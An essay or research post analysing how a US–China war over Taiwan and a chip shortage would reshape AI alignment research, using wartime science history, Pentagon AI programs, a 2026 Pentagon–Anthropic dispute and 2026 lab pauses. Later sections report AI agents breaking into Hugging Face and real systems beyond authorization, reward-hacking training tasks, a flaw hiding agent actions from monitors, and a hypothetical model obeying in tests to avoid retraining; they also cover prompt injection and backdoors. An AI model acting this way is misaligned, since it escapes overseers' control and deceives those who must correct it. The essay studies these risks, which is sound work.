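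Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the Radiation Laboratory, is the most striking example. Its patents in computing and communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their prewar level, then grew to more than ten times that level by 1965. Growth elsewhere came not only from continued government money but also from new companies that started near the wartime laboratories and others that moved in.

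These comparisons may exaggerate the national gain, because an inventor who moved from Ohio to Boston would widen the gap between the two places without inventing anything more. But American patenting as a whole also shifted toward electronics and communications, and it pulled ahead of foreign patenting after the war in the technologies OSRD had funded.

A wartime research program can shape a field even if it produces little in time for the war, as US medical research in World War II shows. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, by Gross and Sampat, reports mixed results during the war but rapid growth afterward in the subjects the program had supported. Decades later, research was still up by about 60% in subjects that had been new and just under 20% in existing ones, according to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*.

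A wartime alignment program might do more for the field after the war than during it, because it would leave behind trained people and new methods. Those would help only if the most dangerous AI systems had not already arrived by then. A wartime capabilities program would also leave behind trained people and new methods.

### Did military money change what physicists studied?

After 1945 the armed services and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over many of OSRD's contracts, so the military kept funding university physics in peacetime. The historian Paul Forman argued in 1987 that this money drew physicists toward devices and techniques the military could use and away from trying to understand nature, even though they believed they were choosing their own problems. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser.

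Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, replied in 1990 that Forman had assumed physics had a natural course to be diverted from. What physicists study has always depended partly on who pays them. Others have pointed out that physicists used military money to answer their own questions.

Forman's critics can point to Willis Lamb, who worked on microwave tubes for radar during the war. In 1947, at a military-supported laboratory at Columbia University, he used microwaves to measure a tiny difference between two energy levels of hydrogen. Under existing theory, the two should have been equal. His result had no obvious military use, but it helped physicists build a better theory of light and matter.

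The maser fits both accounts. Charles Townes, also at Columbia, wanted shorter wavelengths to study molecules, while the Navy wanted them for radar and communications. Townes got his device, and the work also gave the Navy a field of people who could build similar ones. The argument is hard to settle because nobody can observe what physics would have been done with civilian money.

Like Lamb, an alignment researcher could take military money to detect deception in a cyberwarfare agent, then use the same methods to study deception in general. But Lamb worked when physics budgets were growing and a modest experiment took little from anyone else. In a chip shortage, a side project on a frontier model would use chips that someone else urgently wanted. Forman's worry would then apply more strongly than it did in the Cold War, except to alignment work that needs very little compute.

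### Ukraine since 2022

In Ukraine, the fighting reached the laboratories. In late 2022, Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues surveyed about 2,500 Ukrainian researchers and estimated that the country had lost around 20% of its research capacity. Almost a fifth of the researchers had left the country. Of those who stayed, about 15% had given up research and nearly a quarter had lost access to something essential for it. The survey could easily have missed people at the front or without a working internet connection, so the real loss may have been larger.

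Russian scientists lost foreign partners. CERN, the European physics laboratory, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, much as Allied scientists excluded their German colleagues after 1918.

In a war over Taiwan, Taiwanese researchers would be in the Ukrainians' position. Most American AI researchers would be far from the fighting, as American scientists were in 1942. But unlike those scientists, they could lose their supply of chips, which are essential to their research, and so face some of the same problems as the Ukrainians.

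### Safety research inside the atomic bomb project

The Manhattan Project had its own safety researchers. Its Metallurgical Laboratory, at the University of Chicago, built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 and worked out how to make plutonium for bombs. The laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, set up a health division that year under the radiologist Robert Stone. The division's physicists, who called their work "health physics", built instruments to measure radiation, calculated how much shielding a reactor needed and tracked workers' doses. Biologists studied what uranium, plutonium and reactor waste did to animals.

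In January 1944 Glenn Seaborg, one of the chemists who had discovered plutonium, warned Stone that it could be very dangerous inside the body and asked for research to start soon. Plutonium was still extremely scarce, and the bomb designers wanted it too. The next month the project gave 11 milligrams to Joseph Hamilton at Berkeley for animal experiments. By 1945, the project had cut the amount it would allow in a worker's body from 5 micrograms to 1 because of results from animals.

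A weapons program in a great hurry therefore gave some of its scarcest material to safety research, because its workers were about to handle plutonium in quantity. In the 1920s, women who painted watch dials with radium had died of bone disease and cancer, so Stone's group also knew what kind of injury to look for and could measure exposure. Alignment researchers have no comparable record for AI systems that do not exist yet.

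The group could publish almost nothing during the war. The existence of plutonium was secret, and so was its toxicity. Many of the results came out in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and health physics became a civilian profession that protects workers in hospitals and power plants.

Secrecy also hid serious abuse. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors connected with the Manhattan Project injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, almost certainly without informed consent, to learn how quickly the body got rid of it. In 1947, an Atomic Energy Commission memo told staff not to release documents on human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. A classified alignment program could similarly hide a failed safety test, and outside researchers would not learn from it.

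The health physicists influenced shielding, dose limits and procedures, but they had less influence when safety would slow production. At Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, managers sometimes processed reactor fuel before much of its radioactive iodine had decayed, because waiting would have delayed the plutonium. As a result, more of the iodine escaped over nearby farms.

Scientists at the laboratory failed to change the biggest decision, which was how to use the bomb. In June 1945, a seven-member committee there urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a Japanese city. The committee included James Nickson, a doctor from the health division, and its chairman was James Franck, who had worked on poison gas for Germany thirty years earlier. The government dropped the bomb on Hiroshima two months later without a demonstration.

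The closest AI equivalents to health physics would be monitoring and containment, which a military would have its own reasons to accept. Researchers who concluded that the military should not use a model at all would probably have no more influence than Franck did.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Research grew in the United States, where the government had money to spend and the fighting was far away. It shrank in Ukraine, and the average output of university scientists also fell during the First World War. In most of these cases, war narrowed what scientists studied and whom they could tell about it. War would probably restrict AI research in the same ways, but two differences matter for alignment.

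Wartime science was short of people more than of any irreplaceable input. The Manhattan Project was short of plutonium at first, but it built reactors to make more. If Taiwan's fabs were lost, AI programs could not buy enough new chips for years, even with ample money. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) could fund several approaches to the same problem, while an AI program would have to choose which ones got compute.

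Some alignment researchers could keep working through a chip shortage. A physicist who left for the Radiation Laboratory in 1941 had to stop his own research, whereas an alignment researcher who loses her chips still has time to do theory or check other people's results. But governments might recruit alignment researchers too, because they would need people who understand how AI agents go wrong. The field is small enough that losing a few dozen experienced people would hurt it.

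Second, companies already do most frontier AI research, and they direct it toward products and keep much of it private. The physicists whom the government was taking from universities in 1940 had mostly chosen their own subjects and published freely. A war would therefore change the subjects of AI research less than it changed those of university physics.

Companies could also bargain harder than professors. OSRD at first wanted to decide who would own any patents from its contracts, but it gave in after several companies refused to sign. Most companies then got the first right to patent their inventions, while the government could use them free of charge for defense. AI companies would have at least as much leverage, because they have both the chips and the researchers. They could use it to protect their alignment teams, although OSRD's contractors used it for their patents.

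## Which parts of AI research would a war effort fund, and which would it drop?

A military at war would probably pay for alignment research that makes its AI systems harder to fool, more predictable and easier to command. It would have much less reason to fund work on systems that do not exist yet, and it might oppose research on when an AI should refuse an order. The Pentagon's existing research programs fit this pattern, though their known contracts are small.

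### What a military buyer would want

Suppose the US military runs an AI agent that breaks into an enemy port's computer network. The enemy could plant hidden instructions in a file to redirect the agent to another target. The agent could mistake a hospital's network for the port's, or attack systems outside its orders because that is the quickest way to finish. A spy could also have altered the model before the military received it. Alignment researchers already work on all of these problems, and their results could help a commander within months.

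Other alignment researchers ask whether a far more capable agent would behave well in tests and then pursue a different goal once nobody could stop it. The answer would not help this year's operation against the port. Still others ask whose values an AI should serve when its operator, its developer and the people it affects disagree, which an officer would probably leave to the law and the chain of command.

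The ratings in this table are a judgment about what a military would pay for.

| Kind of research | Use to a military buyer | Likely wartime support |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to attack | Stops an enemy from tricking a system | Strong |
| Reliability | Tells commanders when they can trust a system | Strong |
| Following orders | Keeps agents to authorized targets | Strong |
| Detecting tampering | Finds back doors planted by a spy or a supplier | Strong |
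| Interpretability | Helps explain failures and find back doors | Moderate |
| Deception by the model itself | Matters if agents already mislead their operators | Moderate for current systems, weak for future ones |
| Theory about much more capable systems | Almost none during the war | Weak |
| Whose values an AI should serve | Could give a model grounds to refuse orders | Weak, possibly hostile |

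Research on deception might do better than its rating suggests. A model with a planted back door behaves normally until some signal sets it off, and a model that picked up a hidden goal in training may also behave normally until it has an opportunity to pursue that goal. Experiments with deliberately hidden goals give researchers good practice at finding both, so a researcher who wanted to keep her chips could truthfully describe this work as a search for back doors.

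Weak wartime support would also do less harm to theory, which needs almost no compute. Charities could keep paying theorists' salaries. Experiments on how future models might deceive people would suffer more, since they need frontier models and many more chips.

### What the Pentagon already pays for

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds early-stage research for the Pentagon. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said in a talk that about 70% of the agency's programs use AI in some form, Defense and Munitions reported. He also said DARPA wanted AI that the military could trust, particularly for life-or-death recommendations.

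DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program dealt with people who try to deceive AI systems. Its name is misleading for anyone interested in alignment, because the program did not address deception by AI systems themselves. DARPA's *GARD* explains that an attacker can make a model misidentify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The attack can also work on physical objects. Intel, which led one of the program's teams with Georgia Tech, demonstrated a T-shirt that confused an AI system.

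A defense that stops one such attack may fail against the next, so the GARD researchers built Armory, a platform for testing a defense against known attacks and then changing the scenario to see whether it still works. DARPA (2021) released Armory and related tools to the public. The agency later gave defenses from the program to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The transfer suggests the military found them useful, but is weak evidence of how well they would work in battle.

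A newer program, SABER, is meant to fill that gap. Most researchers who fool AI systems do so in a laboratory, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, and DARPA doubts that their findings carry over to real operations. In the program's solicitation, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, DARPA asks for tools to attack battlefield AI, including autonomous vehicles and aircraft, under operational conditions. These attacks can include tampering with the software environment in which a model runs. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes large language models. The program focuses on "discriminative" AI, which sorts inputs into categories such as tank or truck.

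The program closest to frontier AI is Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), which covers generative AI. In June 2024, DARPA (2024) requested proposals for giving mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do, which ordinary tests can't provide. A model that answers 95% of test questions correctly might fail nearly every time on a kind of question the test hardly included, and a commander may need to know in advance which kind that is. DARPA hopes the results will help society as well as the military.

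AIQ may be too new to have shown much. DARPA gave SRI International a contract in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced another that December, worth $3.7 million. At March 2026 prices, that whole sum would rent about 180 H100s for a year. DARPA planned several awards, so the whole program costs more, but 1% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is about 135 times Kitware's contract. Intel said only that its four-year GARD contract was worth multiple millions of dollars.

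The Pentagon pays for robustness and reliability research, mostly on systems much simpler than those alignment researchers worry about. None of the three programs is mainly about AI that deceives its own developers. War could multiply their budgets, but the extra money would probably go first to the problems they already cover.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make a frontier developer change its rules for military use. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts most of what happened, based on undisputed facts.

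American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would select and kill targets without a person's decision.

In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. In the section containing this rule, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The clause governs the military's use of a model and doesn't address the developer's research.

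Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two main ones, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably. The company also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

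Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. On March 3 he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and six days later Anthropic sued in two courts.

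Anthropic won in California. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures against the company in March, and on August 27 she ruled that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond. Part of her evidence was a March 4 email in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal. Two days earlier, Michael had called the company an unacceptable threat in a memo. The Pentagon can still choose another supplier under the ruling, MeriTalk reported.

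On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions". But it held that a company's motives do not matter under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

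On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Trump administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on it two days later, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

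### How much control did the government gain?

The government punished Anthropic but did not get the terms it wanted. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A company with Anthropic's revenue could survive that loss, but a smaller developer with the same principles might not. The government still wanted Anthropic's models. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, the company's newest model.

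During a war over Taiwan, the government could make a worse threat, because a developer that lost its military work could also lose its best chance of getting priority for new chips. Judges would probably be slow to step in. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it gave weight to the country being in "an active military conflict".

The dispute is much weaker evidence that a government would dictate what researchers study. The California court's account of the talks includes no demand that Anthropic drop any research or move its chips to other work. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so it could have dropped them without retraining Claude or changing any experiments.

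The D.C. ruling is more relevant to research. The judges counted Anthropic's training of the model as a way to influence it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They also cited cases in which Claude had refused the government's requests. In one, officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with them to fix the problem. Developers commonly teach models to refuse harmful requests as part of alignment training. If a company can lose military contracts because its models refuse requests, it has a reason to train them to refuse less, and perhaps to spend less on studying refusals.

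The same dispute gives the Pentagon a reason to fund other alignment research. Michael complained in his memo that the military would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or back doors. Lin found that Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the military had deployed it, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new model before deployment. But nobody can yet fully check what a developer has trained into a model, so a military that distrusts its suppliers should want better ways to check.

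Military money could also help with one of Anthropic's two objections, that Claude is too unreliable to control weapons by itself, because the Pentagon can pay researchers to make it more reliable. Testing cannot settle the other objection, which is about whether a government should use AI to watch its own citizens.

### Is obedience the same as alignment?

Pessimists expect a government that treats AI as a weapon to leave few resources for safety research, as in the worst scenario in the LessWrong post on Taiwan. Optimists reply that an army would be the first to suffer if its own AI agents went wrong, so it would pay to control them. They disagree partly because they have different ideas of what an aligned military AI would do.

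In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a lawyer for the America First Policy Institute, which backed the Pentagon in its court dispute with Anthropic, argues that officials answerable to the public should set the terms of war, and that a company selling to the military should not hold a private veto over lawful operations. According to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026), former national security officials, including the former CIA director Leon Panetta, sided with Anthropic and claimed that its position strengthens America's lead in AI. Neither argument is about research budgets, but the first suggests that a military would ask researchers to work on making AI do what lawful commanders tell it.

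Militaries and AI developers need much of the same technical work. A model that secretly pursues its own goal is dangerous to both, and both need a reliable way to give a model any goal at all. If alignment means getting AI to do what the people in charge intend, then much of the research on making models obey is alignment research.

If an officer told an agent in a port's network to cut the power to a whole city, including its hospitals, a perfectly obedient agent would do it. The laws of war require soldiers to refuse clearly criminal orders, and a military could want its agents to do the same, if only to protect itself. The phrase "any lawful use" is only meaningful if someone can tell lawful uses from unlawful ones, and people could not check every case with a million agents running. A military might therefore sponsor some research on when an AI should refuse, as long as the standard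 came from the law rather than the developer.

Making AI obedient would not protect people from a government that used it against them. A leader trying to seize power now needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, but with many obedient AI agents might need only a few engineers. Alignment researchers who worry most about this would see some military research on obedience as harmful.

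Testing is another problem. A military would judge agents by how well they followed orders in exercises, and researchers could measure progress on that. But a capable model with a different goal might obey in every exercise to avoid being retrained. Wartime commanders would be tempted to accept the good results and deploy it.

The optimists therefore seem right about agents already in use, whose failures an army would notice and pay to fix. The pessimists have a stronger case about more capable systems that could hide their failures, because commanders at war would have little reason to look for problems that had not yet hurt them.

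### Would other developers see the results?

Military research does more for alignment if people outside the military can use it. GARD is an encouraging example, since anyone could download its tools. According to MeriTalk, GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, compared the field to cryptography, in which methods improve because outsiders can try to break them.

But GARD was a peacetime program, and it released general tools for testing defenses. Researchers who find a way to fool a particular drone can't publish it without also telling the enemy. SABER deals with weaknesses of this kind, so most of its detailed findings will probably stay secret. In a war, officials would probably classify more of the general methods too, as they did with radar and cryptography in the 1940s.

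Some developers could still get classified results. Anthropic holds a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, though the vetting took 18 months. A nonprofit that applied at the start of a short war might still be waiting after the war ended, unless the government sped up the process. If a few cleared companies built all the most dangerous systems, sharing results with them might be enough. But developers in other countries would still lack the results, as would outside researchers who might catch the companies' mistakes.

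The military also has to tell AI developers about failures. The military version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. If an agent misled an officer on a classified system, the people best placed to correct it would find out only if the Pentagon told them.

The break-even model can include the loss from secrecy. Let $m$ be the fraction of alignment work that moves to military problems, and let $v$ be that work's value to everyone else, from 0 if it is secret or irrelevant to 1 if it is as useful as the work it replaced. The useful alignment work done before AI reaches a given level then changes by

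$$s^{a-k}\,r^a\,(1 - m + mv).$$

If the military work is of no use to anyone else, the 23% gain in the model's first example disappears once more than about 19% of alignment work has moved to military projects. If it is half as useful as the work it replaced, the gain lasts until about 38% has moved. Extra military support could make up for some of the loss. If that support raised alignment's share of compute by half, the field could move about 31% of its work into entirely secret projects without a net loss.

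## Would the time gained survive the return of chip supply?

Alignment researchers could gain ground during a chip shortage and lose it afterward. New chips would eventually arrive, and AI companies would combine them with any better methods they had found during the shortage. Most of the delay would probably remain, because a company could not fully catch up until someone had built the chips that the war prevented. It is less certain that the US would still be ahead of China by then, or that companies would have used the time for safety.

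### Chips that pile up and chips that nobody makes

In an agreed pause, governments or companies decide to hold back the most capable AI systems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a chosen level of capability appear, either in one country or worldwide. Chip factories could keep running during the pause, so companies might fill data centers with chips that they could not yet use for the largest training runs, then use them all on the day the pause ended.

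People who debate pausing AI call this unused potential an overhang. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate, gives it as one reason almost nobody really supported a six-month pause, even among those who had signed a letter asking for one. Most people also thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so the pause might have stopped nothing.

Companies normally release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and researchers find new failures along the way. The worry is that with an overhang, a company could skip several of those steps in one training run, and researchers would then see some failures for the first time in a much stronger system.

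*Against "argument from overhang risk"* (August 2023) argues that people who raise overhangs often leave their conclusion unclear. They could mean that a pause does more harm than good, or only that it helps less than it seems to. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, but a two-year pause that delays AI by only one year still gains a year. To establish net harm, they would have to show that the jump when the pause ends is dangerous enough to outweigh the benefit of the whole delay.

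Another reply is that fewer chips would pile up than people expect, because companies that can't train bigger models have less reason to buy them. This argument was more convincing in 2023. Companies now also need many chips to serve users, and they would keep buying them during a pause on training.

A reader's comment on the AI Impacts blog suggests why AI might be more prone to overhangs than other technologies. Progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, but the bottleneck in AI may be compute, which keeps getting cheaper even if AI development pauses. A war over Taiwan would remove this effect by stopping the fabs that make compute cheaper.

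So in a forced pause, hardly any chips sit unused. The overhang consists of better methods, which companies can apply to existing chips immediately and to new chips when supply returns.

A forced pause also needs no trust between rivals. Futurism reported that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell short in February 2026, partly because competitors might keep going. According to an AI laboratory's report summarized by Fudan University, a pause at one company would achieve much less than a pause that leading laboratories in several countries joined and could verify. Losing Taiwan's chips would slow every company that depends on them, and no one would have to negotiate the slowdown.

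### A worked example

This example is only an illustration. A developer's effective compute is its stock of chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and the example sets it to 1 when the war begins. Suppose that compute stays flat for two years while methods improve 3-fold a year. Supply then returns and doubles the stock of chips, all of which run the better methods. Effective compute is now

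$$3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$$

times its level at the start.

Without the war, effective compute would have grown much more. According to *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, the leading American company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year in *AI 2027*. With methods also improving 3-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 10-fold a year. It would pass 18 times its starting level after 15 months and reach 104 times that level after two years.

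| What happens over two years | Effective compute in use just before the end | Just after | Months behind uninterrupted growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war and no pause | 104 | 104 | 0 |
| Forced pause, methods improve 3-fold a year | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Forced pause, methods slow down for lack of experiments | 3.2 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Agreed pause on large training runs, chips and methods keep improving | 1 | 104 | 0 |

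In the second row, doubling the chip stock recovers less than four months of the delay. The developer would need nearly 12 times its old stock to recover the whole delay, which equals the growth in chips that it missed.

The third row, which is more realistic, uses the earlier model of algorithmic progress under flat compute, with a starting rate of 3-fold a year. Some of this loss would be temporary, though, because researchers would have left many ideas untested, and doubling their compute would roughly double how fast they improved their methods.

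The last row is the worst case for an agreed pause, in which companies can keep improving their methods through small experiments and can buy as many chips as before. They would still need months to train a new model, but after that the delay would be gone. An agreement that also limited chips and research would avoid this. Without such limits, a forced pause preserves more of the delay than an agreed one and ends with a smaller jump.

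The size of the jump matters for alignment because the next models would probably resemble the ones researchers had studied during the shortage after a doubling of chips, but might not after a 104-fold jump. A long shortage could also push companies toward new kinds of models that need less compute. Alignment methods developed on today's models might then work less well, even without a jump.

Chip supply could also recover by more than the example assumes. Governments alarmed by the shortage might pay for more fabs than the industry would otherwise have built. If Taiwan's fabs survived the war, their output would add to that, and AI companies could make up the missing growth within a few years. A long recession would have the opposite effect.

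### Would the US still be ahead of China?

A lead lets a company stop and fix a problem without falling behind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Zvi thinks the lead is larger, and doubts in particular that China would advance the frontier much further after catching up (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

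Some people fear that a war would erase this lead, because China's own fabs could keep working and leave it with a larger share of the world's AI chips after a few years of rebuilding. If the two sides were level, neither could slow down without falling behind, even when its AI showed signs of misalignment.

However, China would lose Taiwan's chips too, and American companies would start with a much larger stock of installed chips. If neither side could add chips, the American lead would last longer, because China would need more time to close the same gap.

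Suppose the US is nine months ahead of China when the war begins. At the example's prewar pace, that is a 5.7-fold lead in effective compute. If both sides' methods improve 3-fold a year and neither side adds chips, China needs 19 months to reach the level the US had at the start.

The next table shows what happens if China can add chips and the US can't, assuming both sides improve their methods equally fast.

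| Growth of Chinese compute | Time until China draws level |
|---|---|
| None | It does not |
| 20% a year | More than 9 years |
| Doubles every year | 2.5 years |
| 5-fold a year | 13 months |

No reliable forecast of China's wartime chip output seems to exist. Growth of 20% to 100% a year seems plausible, given how far its fabs trail TSMC's. At those rates, the US would probably stay ahead for the first two years, but it might lose its lead if the war kept its own chip supply low for much longer. Theft of an American model could end the lead much sooner.

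Even a longer US lead may be too short to make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead allows, so he wants a deal with China. He would prefer the US to pause AI research at once, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. A pause caused by a war with China could hardly show that. The war would also put existing cooperation at risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes one example, the hotline for AI incidents that the White House set up with China that September.

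If a deal proved impossible, Lifland thinks the US should go as slowly as it could without losing to China. The two countries' relative position at the end of a war would then determine how cautious the US could be.

### A simulation of an invasion

The 2025 simulation in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* follows the two rival companies of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. In May 2025, OpenBrain has almost nine times as much compute as DeepCent. Without a war, DeepCent would catch up in January 2031, because its compute grows 5-fold a year and OpenBrain's only 3.4-fold.

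The invasion destroys Taiwan's chip industry in March or November 2026. OpenBrain's supply of new chips falls by a factor of up to 18, but it takes over its American rivals' compute, which multiplies its existing stock by 2.5. A merger in May 2026 multiplies DeepCent's stock by the same amount. In January 2027, China may also steal one of OpenBrain's models, which would bring DeepCent level with OpenBrain in research progress.

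In one version of the analysis, research progress rises with the square root of compute, and OpenBrain keeps its lead if China does not steal the model. In the other, progress is proportional to compute, and after a March invasion both companies have done the same total amount of computing within 37 months of May 2025. OpenBrain then has no lead left to use for safety.

According to the post, the war would force both countries to rely on domestic chips, but its code reduces only OpenBrain's supply. DeepCent's compute keeps growing at its prewar rate of 5-fold a year. With a March invasion, DeepCent overtakes OpenBrain in compute after about 15 months and has two and a half times as much after two years. If DeepCent's supply also fell by a factor of 18, OpenBrain would still have more than four times as much compute as DeepCent after two years. These comparisons are calculated from the numbers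 in the code.

The code also favors OpenBrain by letting its reduced supply grow 3.4-fold a year after the invasion. At that rate, supply recovers from even an 18-fold cut in about 29 months, well before a new fab would normally open. Both invasion dates have also now passed. The simulation is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows how much the race depends on the chips China could make during a war.

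### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, which gives a little evidence about how AI developers use extra time. Most of the details come from the companies' own publications, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers OpenAI's second pause, and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) covers Anthropic's latest.

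| Pause | Cause | What stopped, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training tasks were getting past its checks | Changes to those tasks, for about a month |
| OpenAI, July–August | Its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until August 28 |
| Anthropic, July–August | Its models broke into real systems during misconfigured tests | Outside hacking tests; riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks |
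| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training of its most capable models, until October 1 |
| Anthropic, November | A decision to require higher standards, with no incident | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI rebuilt the systems in which it runs experiments and decided case by case which work could restart. It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, giving that work priority while approved systems were scarce.

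Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work while its largest run was paused. A later Fortune article (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August, during the pause. OpenAI did not say how many of those experiments were for safety, but the pause evidently left plenty of room for capabilities research.

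In September OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company used a vast amount of computing power on this and that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those environments to the outside. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the agents found ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its most capable models without internet access.

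In an earlier outside review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found more problems, including a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

Anthropic's April pause came before its public incidents. Staff were producing training tasks faster than they could check them, and some tasks let a model earn rewards by cheating. During the pause, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and put them back only after repairs. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

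The summer pause gave Anthropic time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its closed test environments, the company told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). To study why models take unauthorized actions, its researchers also trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. The model then attacked simulated outside systems to get higher scores. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same tests. In a separate assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned of such severe misalignment, and said it had added new ones.

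Some of this was alignment research, but most of the effort went into security and monitoring. The November delay has similar aims. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have already moved from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are due to follow. Smaller research projects continue.

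*Same Song, New Ticker* questions the November delay because no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and it released two other models in November as the delay began. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but outsiders can't tell how much faster Anthropic would have moved without it.

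### Why an incident directs effort to safety and a war may not

A company learns from an incident what it needs to fix. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI organized its plan around containment, monitoring, alignment and its response to future incidents. Losing Taiwan's chip supply would give companies different urgent tasks, such as finding chips, keeping old ones running and getting more out of each. Some engineers who had been preparing for bigger data centers would be free for other work, and their employers would have good reason to put them on efficiency, which is capabilities research.

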